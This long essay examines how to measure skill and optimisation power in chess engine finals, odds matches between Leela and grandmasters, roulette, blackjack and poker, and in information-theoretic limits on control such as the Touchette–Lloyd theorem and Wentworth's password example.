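TCEC avoids this problem by choosing the openings. In its report on the season 23 final, the African Chess Confederation explains that engines had become so good that only heavily biased openings could separate them. Each opening gives one side a comfortable advantage, and the engines play it twice, swapping sides. The best openings are close to the border between a win and a draw, where a small mistake changes the result. If the bias is too large, each engine wins with the better side, and the pair of games doesn't show which engine is stronger.

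Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the finals that Stockfish has won. In each of the season 14 and 16 finals, which ended in 2019, 81 of the 100 games were drawn. Only 47 were drawn in season 27, 43 in season 28 and 36 in season 29, which ended in April 2026. The engines didn't get worse over that time, so draw rates from different seasons can't show how close engines are to perfect play unless one also knows the openings.

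Nobody knows the value of any of these openings, but playing each one twice, with the engines swapping sides, sets an exact limit on what an engine can score against a perfect opponent. Each engine gets the better side once, so two perfect players would score one point each over the two games. Over 100 games, a perfect opponent would have held Stockfish to 50 points. Stockfish scored 59 against Reckless in season 29, so Reckless's mistakes gave away nine more points than Stockfish's did. How many mistakes the two engines made is still unknown.

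### Giving away a piece

Chess players have long evened out games between unequal opponents by having the stronger side start without a piece, which they call giving odds. Engines now give odds to grandmasters. Nobody has proved that a player who starts a knight down must lose, but the position is lost by ordinary standards, and starting a queen down is hopeless. Any points an engine scores from these positions come from its opponent's mistakes.

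Most of the recent matches involve Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on a neural network. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs its odds-playing versions on his own computers. In the table, "3+2" means the human had three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela starts without | Time (minutes + seconds) | Opponent | Date | Points (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
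| A knight | 3+2 | David Navara | March 2024 | 1.5–4.5 |
| A knight | 3+2 | Awonder Liang | December 2024 | 8–2 |
| A knight | 60+30 | Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 90+30 | 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | 22–9 |
| A queen, for a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | Early 2026 | 14–20 |

In the last row the opponent also gave up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes that contest, which offered 300 dollars to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row. Several grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried at this speed. Only Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, succeeded, and even he lost more games than he won on his first day.

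The Jerusalem games were slow and had prizes for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates that Leela, playing without a rook, performed like a player rated 2321 with all the pieces. It estimates that at this speed Leela would be evenly matched at rook odds with a human rated about 2400, the level of an international master, and at knight odds with one rated about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. The knight-odds estimate is based on less evidence, since Leela played only two such games in Jerusalem. It won both, but Benjamin, rated 2473, had narrowly beaten an earlier version in January.

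When every move loses against perfect play, backward induction gives them all the same value, so it can't help a player choose between them. Kaufman points out in a forum thread, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one is the one with the higher expected result. The choice can therefore depend on the opponent.

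Leela's odds versions are built to find those moves. Grandmaster Sadler thinks playing the best moves matters much less in odds games than creating and maintaining tension, even if that means sacrificing another pawn or two. Leela also avoids exchanging pieces and tries to keep the position closed. In Jerusalem it usually won through complications that a master could have solved with enough time. It lost five games, all to opponents whose moves a strong engine rated at least 97% accurate, while some players who reached 90 to 92% still lost.

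In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), one contributor supposed that such tricks work on people but probably not on other engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that a side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since being behind by nine pieces to eight is better than by five to four. In his tests, the odds versions also did far better than normal engines against programs trained to play like humans. He thought their advantage against traditional engines was probably smaller, but still clear.

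### What the odds matches can establish

The matches show that skill can make up for a rook against a master with plenty of time, and for most of a queen against nearly any human playing fast. In fast games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela had a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Kaufman notes that the gap between fast and slow human play is usually about 500 points and concludes that odds widen it.

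The choice of opponents could account for the difference. The Jerusalem players had an average rating of only 2166, and many were juniors who were probably better than their ratings. Leela also plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score half the points at these odds, so it often allows weaker players an early draw by repetition. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it performed at 2417, which leaves a gap of 492 points, about the usual amount. But it played only 17 games against them, too few to settle the matter.

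At the fastest speeds, chess results depend partly on how quickly a player can move a mouse. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, wouldn't be surprised if someone rated 2600 did better than Magnus Carlsen in one-minute games at queen odds, and points out that mouse speed doesn't help in a slow game. A ceiling measured in one-minute games therefore reflects the mouse and the clock as well as chess.

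An engine's failure at a given handicap doesn't show that a better engine would also fail. Playing without a knight, Leela lost to Navara in March 2024 with an ordinary network. Nine months later, with a network trained for odds games, it beat Liang at the same handicap and speed, though Liang's rating was almost the same as Navara's. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the new network also beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at 15+10, with fourteen wins, two draws and two losses.

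Leela also wasn't using all the computing power it could have used. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports a limit of 20,000 positions per move, which let Leela answer almost at once, while Benjamin had an hour or more. Kaufman raised the limit to 30,000 after the first day, when Leela was losing, and it won one of the remaining games and drew the others. As he admits, five games are too few to show that the higher limit improved its results.

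A success sets a lower bound on the best achievable result. Leela scored 22 points out of 31 in Jerusalem, so at least that score was feasible against those players at that speed. No such match can set an upper bound, because a better engine might have posed harder problems. The match also cannot show that anyone could avoid losing from a rook down against perfect play, since every point Leela won there depended on a human mistake.

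## Measuring skill where chance decides part of the result

In roulette, blackjack, backgammon and poker, a single result rarely shows how good a player is, so one has to judge the player's policy. *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests asking how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all the plans the agent could have chosen. One can do this when one knows the probabilities of the plan's outcomes or can carry out the plan many times.

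### Roulette and the gambler's goal

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36. A winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, so the gambler loses 1/37 of the stake, or 2.7%, on average. A bet on red wins in 18 of the 37 pockets and pays 1 to 1, which gives the same average loss. No betting system, such as doubling the stake after every loss, can change this, because every bet loses the same fraction on average, whatever its size. A system only affects how much the gambler stakes in total and how the wins and losses are distributed.

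The distribution matters a great deal to someone with a target. Suppose a gambler has 100 units, needs 200, and has no use for any smaller amount. They bet on red with the same stake s each time, until they have either 200 units or nothing. Their chance of success is

1 / (1 + (19/18)^(100/s))

| Stake on each spin | Chance of reaching 200 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.6% | 2.7 |
| 25 | 44.6% | 10.8 |
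| 10 | 36.8% | 26.4 |
| 1 | 0.45% | 99.1 |

The casino takes 1/37 of each bet on average. The gambler places an average of about 3,670 bets with one-unit stakes, but only one when staking 100 at once.

In the 1960s the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that *bold play*, always staking everything or just enough to reach the target if that is less, is the best policy when the odds favour the casino and only one kind of even-money bet is available. A gambler who can also bet on single numbers, in fractions of a unit, can do slightly better. If they always stake just enough for one win to bring them to 200, they succeed 49.0% of the time, because they stop at the first win and stake only about 72 units on average. No policy can reach 50%, because the gambler would then finish with 100 units on average, and every bet lowers the average.

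The difference between these policies is large when measured in bits. Against a baseline of one-unit bets, reaching 200 units is worth 7.8 bits, and the bold gambler gets there almost half the time. Nobody can influence the wheel, but skill still matters because the gambler ranks 199 units no higher than none.

A gambler who only wants as much money as possible on average does best by not betting. Whether roulette involves any skill therefore depends partly on whether declining to play counts as an available action. *Skill and Strategy in Games* (Dreef, 2005), a doctoral thesis from Tilburg University, discusses a related problem. Since every bet loses on average, the optimal player stakes the minimum. A beginner who stakes more loses more, so roulette appears to be a game one can learn to play better. Measuring the result per unit staked removes this apparent skill. That measure is reasonable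 for comparing casino games, but it ignores the size of the stake, which is the only thing that matters to the gambler who needs 200.

### Is the wheel random, or has nobody predicted it?

These calculations assume that the gambler knows nothing about where the ball will land. But the ball follows the laws of mechanics, and casinos traditionally accept bets for some time after it starts moving. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, review attempts to take advantage of this and test two methods of their own.

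The mathematician Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the best-known early attempt to predict roulette. Thorp described the method in 1969 and only later revealed that Shannon had worked on it with him. About a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied were slightly tilted. On a tilted wheel the ball tends to leave the rim from one side, so the gambler mainly has to predict where the numbers will be at that moment. Thorp claimed an average profit of 15% of the stake on such wheels, rising to 44% with a pocket-sized computer, but his paper gave no equations that others could check.

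Later gamblers used similar methods. In the late 1970s a group of physicists including Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard took a computer hidden in a shoe to Las Vegas casinos. In 2004 three people won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones. The police arrested them, but they had broken no law and kept the money.

Small and Tse's model applies to a level wheel. The ball stays against the rim until its speed falls to a value that depends only on the slope and radius of the track, however hard the croupier threw it. If the ball is turning at angular speed ω, slows at a constant rate a, and leaves the rim at speed ω₀, the time left is

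t = (ω − ω₀) / a

Timing the ball's successive laps gives ω and a. The ball then slides inwards to the metal deflectors, which takes the same time on every spin. Timing the wheel as well shows which number will be under the ball when it reaches the deflectors. The model treats the bounces after that as random.

In the first test, Small pressed a button each time the ball and the wheel passed a fixed point. The method predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins. Betting on 18 numbers at that success rate would return 36/18 × 13/22 − 1, a profit of 18% of the stake. The abstract presents this as an expected return of "at least 18%", which is far too confident for 22 spins. Small and Tse put the probability of the result arising by chance below 15%, but an exact calculation gives about 22% for 13 or more correct guesses. The data are consistent with true success rates from about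 39% to 77%, which correspond to returns from a 23% loss to a 53% profit. If the true advantage is as large as the one they measured, a standard test would need about 140 spins to detect it four times out of five. The method also predicted the exact pocket three times, which happens by chance in about 2% of such runs.

For the second test, they mounted a camera above a casino-grade wheel, recorded 700 spins, and noted how far the ball landed from the predicted pocket each time. If the predictions were worthless, all 37 possible distances would be equally common, and the counts for about four of them would fall outside a 90% confidence range by luck. Seven fell outside that range, and two fell outside the 99% range, where luck would put fewer than one on average. One of those two was the predicted pocket, which came up more often than expected by chance. This is better evidence that prediction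 works than the 22 spins, but it doesn't establish a profit of any particular size.

Small and Tse call the margin for profit slim and expect that a casino could remove most of it with small changes to the wheel or to how the croupier throws the ball. A casino could remove the margin entirely by closing the betting before the throw.

In Golden Ten, a game once played in the Netherlands, a ball circles a fixed, cone-shaped bowl and rolls down towards a ring of 26 numbers. Players bet after watching the first part of its path, so they can try to predict where it will land. A correct number pays back 24 times the stake, so a player who picks at random loses 7.7% of the stake on average, much more than at roulette. Dutch law requires a licence for games of chance but not for games of skill, so it mattered legally whether good players could predict the ball well enough to overcome this loss.

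### Three ways to play blackjack

In blackjack, the player and the dealer each try to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. The dealer follows a fixed rule, usually to keep drawing cards until the total is at least 17. The player goes first and can see one of the dealer's cards.

A blackjack player who copies the dealer's rule loses about 5.5% of the stake on average, according to *Blackjack Win Percentage*, an undated page on a gambling website. A rough calculation supports this figure. Dealers go over 21 in about 28% of hands. If the player uses the same rule, both would go over in about 8% of hands, and the player loses all of these because the player goes first. The bonus for being dealt an ace and a ten-value card gives back a little over 2%, which leaves a loss of between 5% and 6%.

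*Basic strategy* specifies the best action for each combination of the player's hand and the dealer's visible card, ignoring cards from earlier hands. According to the same website, it reduces the casino's advantage to about zero. More than half of the improvement, 3.2 percentage points, comes from knowing when the dealer's visible card is low enough to stop at a total between 12 and 16. Doubling the stake at the right moments adds another 1.6 points. The exact figures depend on the casino's rules.

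*Card counting* also uses the cards that have already gone. In the High-Low system, the player adds one for each card from 2 to 6 and subtracts one for each ten-value card or ace. A high count means that many high cards remain, which favours the player. The player gets the bonus more often, and the dealer, who must draw on 16, goes over 21 more often. The counter therefore bets more when the count is high. *Blackjack in Holland Casino's* (van der Genugten, 1995) studied the game under the rules of the Dutch state casinos. It found that both the High-Low system and Thorp's Ten Count could produce a positive expected gain there, and concluded that a player can beat the dealer in practice.

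Counting cards changes what the player knows about the next card, and so how much they bet on it and how they play the hand, but it doesn't change which card comes. Predicting where a roulette ball will land is similar in this respect.

### Comparing a beginner, an optimal player and a fictive player

The Dutch licensing law led to one of the two main ways of separating skill from luck. A law firm commissioned a study of Golden Ten, which became van der Genugten and Borm (1991), in *Golden Ten*. They developed a measure of how much skill a game involves, and later refined it. It compares the average results of three players:

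- A *beginner* knows the rules and plays a simple strategy.
- An *optimal player* makes the best use of all the information that the game provides.
- A *fictive player* also knows in advance how the cards, dice or wheel will turn out, but can't change them.

The later version of the measure, as Dreef presents it, is

relative skill = (optimal − beginner) / (fictive − beginner)

Relative skill is the *learning effect* divided by the sum of the learning effect and the *random effect*. The learning effect is how much a beginner could gain by learning to play perfectly, and the random effect is how much more the optimal player could gain by knowing what chance will bring. Relative skill is 0 if nothing can be learned, as in roulette measured per unit staked, and 1 if chance plays no part. The optimal player's result is the ceiling for real players, and only the fictive player, who knows what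 chance will bring, can exceed it.

Dreef analyses a simple poker game. Three players each put 2 units into the pot and receive one card, which is equally likely to be high or low. Each player in turn may pass or bet 8 units. Once someone has bet, the others can only match the bet or fold. If everyone passes, they all take their 2 units back. Otherwise, the remaining player with the highest card wins the pot, and tied players split it.

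Dreef's beginner bets or matches with a high card, and passes or folds with a low one. The measure assumes that the other two players cooperate against each type of player as well as they can. When the beginner goes first and passes, they know the beginner's card is low. The third player can then bet even with a low card, and the beginner folds. A fictive player would know that this was a bluff, so bluffing against one is pointless. The results for the first player are:

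| First player's card | The other two cards | Number of deals (out of 8) | Beginner | Fictive player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| High | One high, one low | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| High | Both high | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Both low | 1 | −2 | +4 |
| Low | At least one high | 3 | −2 | −2 |

On average, the beginner loses a quarter of a unit per game and the fictive player wins half a unit. The whole difference comes from the deal in which all three cards are low. The fictive player knows the cards are all low and bets, while the others fold.

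The optimal player can't see the other cards but can make bluffing riskier. By passing with a high card one time in six, the first player sometimes catches a bluffer. This reduces the average loss to a twelfth of a unit, and the other two can't push it any higher. Dreef's results for all three positions are:

| Type of player | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0 | −0.167 |
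| Optimal | −0.083 | −0.083 | 0.100 | −0.022 |
| Fictive | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Relative skill is therefore (−0.022 + 0.167) / (0.500 + 0.167), or 0.22.

For blackjack, van der Genugten and Borm put the beginner's average result at −0.041 per unit staked, and the fictive player's at about 1. The optimal player gains 0.020 if the dealer uses one pack of cards but only breaks even with six, because each card dealt then reveals less about the rest. The formula gives 0.06 for one pack and 0.04 for six. The original 1991 formula also took account of the worst possible player, and on the same figures it gives 12 and 8 out of 100, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Golden Ten was the only casino game van der Genugten and Borm knew of that involved more skill than blackjack. They could not calculate its optimum, so they used real players' results to set a lower bound,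 which was already higher than the figure for blackjack.

The measure depends heavily on who counts as a beginner. If the casino handed out a leaflet explaining when to bluff and when to pass with a high card, beginners would play better and relative skill would fall, although the rules and cards had not changed. For one-pack blackjack, replacing the beginner with someone who copies the dealer raises the figure from 0.059 to 0.071. Choosing a beginner is similar to using a fixed reference agent as a baseline. *Average Controllability Measures for Solitaire Games* avoids this choice by measuring a player's control from the rules alone, but so far only for games with one player.

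An early version of the measure counted matching pennies as a game of pure skill. In this game, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. There are no cards or dice, so the game's random effect was zero. The result was strange because the best policy is to choose at random, which anyone can do. Dreef, Borm and van der Genugten (2004), in *A new relative skill measure for games with chance elements*, changed the definition so that such games no longer automatically count as games of skill. The fictive player now also knows what the opponents' random choices will be, which gives matching pennies a relative skill of 0.

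Relative skill also doesn't measure difficulty. Chess and tic-tac-toe both score 1, since neither involves chance. Van der Genugten and Borm accept this, because the legal test concerns only how much influence players have compared with chance. But the Dutch Supreme Court had ruled in 1965 that the test is what the great majority of players achieve in practice. A measure based on the optimal player doesn't test that, so a game that only a few experts can beat could still pass.

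### Using the spread of players' ratings

The other approach starts from real results. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, gave players Elo ratings in each game and compared how widely the ratings spread. Ratings spread out when skill matters but stay close together in a game of pure chance, because nobody wins more often than anyone else in the long run.

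Everyone starts at 0, and after each match a player's rating changes as follows:

new rating = old rating + k × (actual score − expected score)

The expected score depends on the difference between the two players' ratings and is calculated with the same formula as in chess. A large k makes ratings respond quickly to improvement but also to luck, so Duersch and colleagues chose the k for each game that best predicted the results. They then calculated the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, among players with at least 25 matches.

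Courts often ask whether a game depends *predominantly* on chance, so the team also built a benchmark that is half chance, called "50%-chess". They took 4.25 million chess games and replaced a random half of the results with coin flips, keeping the proportion of draws the same. The last two columns of the table describe a player rated one standard deviation above the opponent.

| Game | Standard deviation | Chance of winning one match | Matches needed for a 75% chance of being ahead |
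|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 278.9 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 44.9 | 56.4% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 24.8 | 53.6% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 |
| Crazy eights, three players | 2.3 | 50.3% | 12,637 |

Poker and backgammon, a race in which dice limit the possible moves, both fall below the benchmark. The team had to replace about three-quarters of the chess results with coin flips to make the spread in chess as narrow as in poker. They conclude that poker depends mostly on chance, although skill has a clear effect in every game they tested.

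People nevertheless make a living from poker. Duersch and colleagues attribute this partly to professionals playing many matches, often several at once. Professionals also look for weak opponents. The average gap in strength between two poker opponents was 1.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.66 in chess, where players usually meet others of similar strength.

The spread of ratings depends on the players as well as the game. If everyone on a website played the same perfect strategy, their ratings would be equal and the game would look like pure chance, even if a beginner would lose badly to them. The poker data come from online tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee, and a different group of players could give a different spread.

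The method probably also underestimates skill in games with a lot of luck. A player who wins 72.9% of the time at chess should win about 61% when coin flips decide half the games, which corresponds to a lead of 81 rating points. The measured standard deviation in 50%-chess is only 45 points, probably because all players start at 0 and luck makes it harder for the ratings to spread as far apart as the players' real abilities. This affects the benchmark too, so the order of the games is more reliable than the winning chances in the table.

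The measured role of luck also depends on what counts as one match. In these data, a match of two-player poker is a whole tournament, which lasts until one player has all the chips. A single hand would involve far more luck. In the German card game skat, which also fell below the benchmark, a match on the website consisted of three to twelve hands. German courts treat skat as a game of skill if it is played in tournaments of at least 36 hands.

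*Measuring Skill in More-Person Games with Applications to Poker* extends the comparison of beginners and optimal players, and classifies Straight Poker, a simplified version of the game, as a game of skill. This is compatible with the finding of Duersch and colleagues, because the two studies cover different versions of poker and the first measures how much a player could learn, while the second measures how much players actually differ. Neither method shows where the law should draw the line between games of skill and games of chance. Even the 50% benchmark depends on choosing chess as the example of pure skill, and it would be higher with Go.

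Banerjee, De and colleagues (2024), in *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking*, instead compare the win rates of newer and more experienced players in chess, rummy, ludo and teen patti, a three-card Indian betting game. Experience helped clearly in rummy, less in ludo, and much less in teen patti. Using new players' actual results partly solves the problem of defining a beginner. However, players who lose often may give up, which would make experience look more useful than it is.

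### How repetition turns a small edge into near-certainty

In Discover's *Are the Best Gamblers Skilled, or Just Lucky?*, Heeb compares poker to pitching in baseball. A weak pitcher can throw one good ball, so judging a pitcher's skill takes many throws. Heeb sees the key issue as how long skill takes to outweigh chance.

The table gives the chance of having won more rounds than lost. It treats each round as an independent bet at even money. For blackjack, it uses the optimal player's 2% advantage with one pack, which corresponds to winning 51% of rounds.

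| Rounds | Roulette, betting on red (48.6%) | Blackjack, optimal play (51%) | Poker, one standard deviation better (53.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| 101 | 39.3% | 58.0% | 74.7% |
| 1,001 | 19.6% | 73.7% | 98.2% |
| 10,001 | 0.3% | 97.7% | Over 99.99% |

The average result grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Playing a hundred times as many rounds therefore makes the edge ten times as large compared with luck. In roulette the edge belongs to the casino, so the gambler who needed 200 units did best with a single bet. In real blackjack the edge takes somewhat longer to show than the table suggests, because doubled stakes make the results more variable.

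Finding out whether a player has any edge also takes many matches. A standard test needs about 1,400 matches to distinguish a player who wins 53.3% of the time from one who wins 50%, and even then it succeeds only four times out of five. After 100 matches, most players this good would look no different from lucky or average ones.

The score in bits also grows with the number of matches, as it did with Deep Blue's wins. Suppose the baseline is an equal contest, and the better poker player wins exactly their expected 53.3% of matches. An equal player would do at least as well over 1,001 matches about 1.9% of the time, so the result is worth 5.8 bits. The same winning rate over 10,001 matches is worth about 35 bits. A fairer figure is the divergence per match between the two sets of odds, which is the exchanged version of Garrabrant's measure. For the poker player, it is about 0.003 bits. For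 a chess player one standard deviation above the opponent, it is about 0.16 bits if we ignore draws, or fifty times as much.

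## How much observation adds to control

A card counter and a player who ignores the count can take the same actions at a blackjack table, but the counter can win more because the counter knows more when choosing among them.

Two lamps in a closed room make a simpler example. Each lamp is independently equally likely to be on or off, and each has a switch outside the room that flips it. The agent wants both lamps off and may press either switch, both or neither. If it can't see the lamps, it succeeds one time in four whatever it does. If it can see one lamp, it can make sure that lamp is off, and it succeeds half the time. If it can see both, it can always succeed. The highest success rate it can achieve rises with what it sees, even though the switches stay the same.

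Seeing more can't reduce the best result an agent can achieve here, because a policy may ignore what the agent sees. With m actions and k possible observations, there are mᵏ policies that don't use randomness, and m of them take the same action whatever the agent observes. An agent with four actions that sees one lamp, which is either on or off, has 16 such policies, including the 4 that a blind agent has. Extra information can harm an agent when other players react to it, as when poker players refuse to bet against someone who has seen their cards.

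### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a system measures how uncertain its state is. If X is the state and p(x) is the probability that it is x, the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the state. The two lamps have 2 bits of entropy, one for each lamp. A lamp that is certainly off has none, and one that is off 89% of the time has half a bit.

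*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For the state X and the agent's action C, it is

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. If an agent presses the first switch exactly when the first lamp is on, anyone who watches the switches can tell whether that lamp started on, so the mutual information is 1 bit. An agent that sees both lamps but always presses both switches has a mutual information of 0, because its action doesn't depend on what it sees.

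### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observation can add to control. They compared *open-loop* controllers, which act without observing the system, with *closed-loop* controllers, whose actions depend on what they observe. *Proof Explained*, a post from Altair's group Dovetail Research, calls the two kinds *blind* and *sighted*.

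Let X be the state before the action and X′ the state after it. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

Here B is the largest fall in entropy any blind controller could achieve. Each bit of information the action carries about the initial state can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond B.

With the lamps, B is 0 because pressing a switch rearranges the four possible states without merging any of them. A blind agent is therefore as uncertain after pressing a switch as before, and pressing at random doesn't help.

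| What the agent sees | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy afterwards (bits) | Uncertainty removed (bits) | Chance that both lamps are off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| One lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both lamps | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With a master switch that turned both lamps off, a blind agent could remove both bits of uncertainty, and looking through the window would add nothing.

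The proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, takes four steps.

1. Consider only the occasions when the sighted controller takes one particular action, c. On those occasions the initial state has probabilities of its own. A blind controller that always took action c, in a system with those probabilities, would get the same results. The entropy therefore falls by at most B on those occasions.
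2. The same is true of every other action, so it is true on average: H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B.
3. On average, someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does: H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. So H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X′|C) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B, and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

Because of step 1, B has to be the best blind result from *any* starting probabilities, not just the actual ones. A domain from *Proof Explained* shows why. A computer holds a string of five bits and the agent enters another. If they match, the computer's string becomes 00000; otherwise it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random.

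Suppose the computer starts with one of two strings, each equally likely. An agent that knows which one reduces the entropy by 1 bit, removing all the uncertainty. A blind agent guesses wrong half the time, and the entropy rises by 2.48 bits. B is still 0, because it is the largest reduction a blind agent can achieve under any starting probabilities, and a blind agent does best when the starting string is certain, where it can enter that string and keep the entropy at 0. With one bit of information, the limit is therefore a reduction of 1 bit, which the informed agent reaches. If B were −2.48, the limit would be −1.48, and the informed agent would exceed it.

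### Wasted information

A controller can easily fall short of the theorem's upper limit. Suppose a dirty window makes the agent misjudge a lamp 11% of the time, and the agent presses the switch whenever the lamp looks on. The lamp then ends up on 11% of the time. If it was equally likely to start on or off, this removes half a bit of uncertainty, which is exactly as much information as the view provides. But if the lamp was already off 95% of the time, its entropy was only 0.29 bits, and the same policy raises it to 0.5, so the agent should have left the switch alone.

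Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper describes a controller that measures how far an object is from a target and moves it back. Suppose the typical measurement error is as large as the object's typical distance from the target. Moving the object by the full measured distance removes no uncertainty, because the measurement error replaces the original distance. Moving it by half that distance removes half a bit, the most the theorem allows. Their efficiency score, the uncertainty removed by observing divided by the mutual information, is 0 for the full correction and 1 for the half correction.

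When a controller observes repeatedly, each observation can add to its control only through information it could not have inferred from its earlier readings and actions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar limits on the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback.

### A predictable result can be a bad one

An agent that sees both lamps can turn both on as reliably as it can turn both off. Either way, it removes 2 bits of uncertainty. For an owner who wants the lamps off, the optimisation power is 2 bits if both end up off and 0 if both end up on.

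The 2000 paper acknowledges that control takes more than limiting entropy, but calls the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite. A thermostat or an autopilot needs that ability because it has to hold something steady, but some goals don't require it, such as a casino's goal of shuffling its cards.

The theorem still limits some of the scores that account for preferences. If all states are equally likely at the start, and would remain equally likely without optimisation, the fall in entropy equals the divergence between the final probabilities and the baseline. Garrabrant's measure with the distributions swapped can't exceed that divergence. An agent that sees one of the two lamps therefore scores at most 1 bit on this measure, whatever the agent wants.

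### Wentworth's question and the password

Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits adds at most n bits of optimisation, but he measured optimisation differently from Touchette and Lloyd. In his set-up, the agent receives a random goal, observes something about the domain, and acts. The score is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome under the best policy, which is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. It measures how much choice the agent has, so an agent that can reliably produce any one of 1,024 outcomes on request scores 10 bits.

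With one lamp and one switch, the conjecture holds. A blind agent leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off, so its final state carries no information about the goal. An agent that sees the lamp can turn it on or off as requested, so one bit of observation gives it one bit of choice.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on suggestions from a commenter. An agent can send a message of a million bits, but the message arrives only if the agent also enters a random 50-bit password. Otherwise the output is 0. An agent that hasn't seen the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so it has about a billionth of a bit of choice on average. Observing the password's 50 bits raises that to a million bits, which multiplies the agent's choice by about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion.

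A single bit of observation can also add a great deal of control. Suppose a message of 1,001 bits arrives only if its last bit matches a hidden coin flip. An agent that sees the coin can choose the other 1,000 bits freely. An agent that doesn't see it loses half its messages, so it has only about 500 bits of choice. The gain grows without limit as the message gets longer. Wentworth at first suspected that one bit of observation could at most double the amount of choice, but in his own example, which is similar to the lamp, it raises the amount from 0 bits to 1, which is more than double.

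The password example is consistent with the theorem because uncertainty and choice are different quantities. The table shows both for a given outcome, which is either the state of the lamps or the message that arrives. In the second row, a timer turns both lamps off whatever the agent does. In the third, the output starts at 0.

| Domain | Uncertainty removed, blind (bits) | Uncertainty removed, sighted (bits) | Choice, blind (bits) | Choice, sighted (bits) |
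|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps with switches | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two lamps on a timer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Message behind a password | About 0 | 0 | About 0.000000001 | 1,000,000 |

Knowing the password increases the number of outputs the agent can choose between. For any given goal, though, it removes almost no uncertainty about the password system's output, because that output is predictable either way. Without the password, the output is almost certainly 0, and with it, the output is the message the agent wanted to send.

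### How much observation can raise the chance of success

Wentworth's conjecture is true of a third quantity, the chance of hitting a particular target. Suppose an observation can take K values. A blind agent can guess the value, picking each with equal probability, and then do what the sighted agent would do on seeing it. The guess is right one time in K, so the blind agent succeeds at least 1/K as often as the sighted one. Observing can therefore multiply the chance of success by at most K, a gain of at most log₂ K bits.

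Each visible lamp doubles the chance of getting both lamps off. In the password example, K is 2⁵⁰. An agent pressing keys at random would get one particular message through once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁵⁰ tries, so success scores 1,000,050 bits against that baseline. An agent that knew which message to send but not the password would gain a million of those bits, and seeing the password would add the other 50.

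This limit is easy to apply because it requires only a count of the possible observations, but it is informative only when a blind agent rarely succeeds. A blackjack player who could see the dealer's face-down card would learn one of ten values. Players win far more than one hand in ten without seeing that card, so a limit of ten times as many wins does not rule out any win rate.

Commenters disagreed about how often the world resembles a lock. One thought that if it generally did, we would have magic, and a short formula or gesture would produce enormous effects. Another replied that a few facts do have enormous effects, such as Maxwell's equations in electronics, or the right catalyst for the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives. The first commenter answered that these are facts about laws, not about the current state of anything. A chemist who knows which catalyst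 to use still has to know what is in each tank.

Another objection was that a switch only selects between outcomes somebody has already prepared, and that most of the optimisation went into building the switch. Someone with a stolen bank password, for example, can move money only because the bank has built a system for moving it. This matters for deciding who deserves the credit, but not for finding the agent's ceiling, since the bank's system is part of the domain.

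### Working out what an agent must have observed

*Proof Explained* applies the theorem in reverse. If an agent reduces entropy by more than B, its actions must carry at least as much information about the initial state as the excess over B. An observer can therefore infer, without looking inside the agent, that it is using observations.

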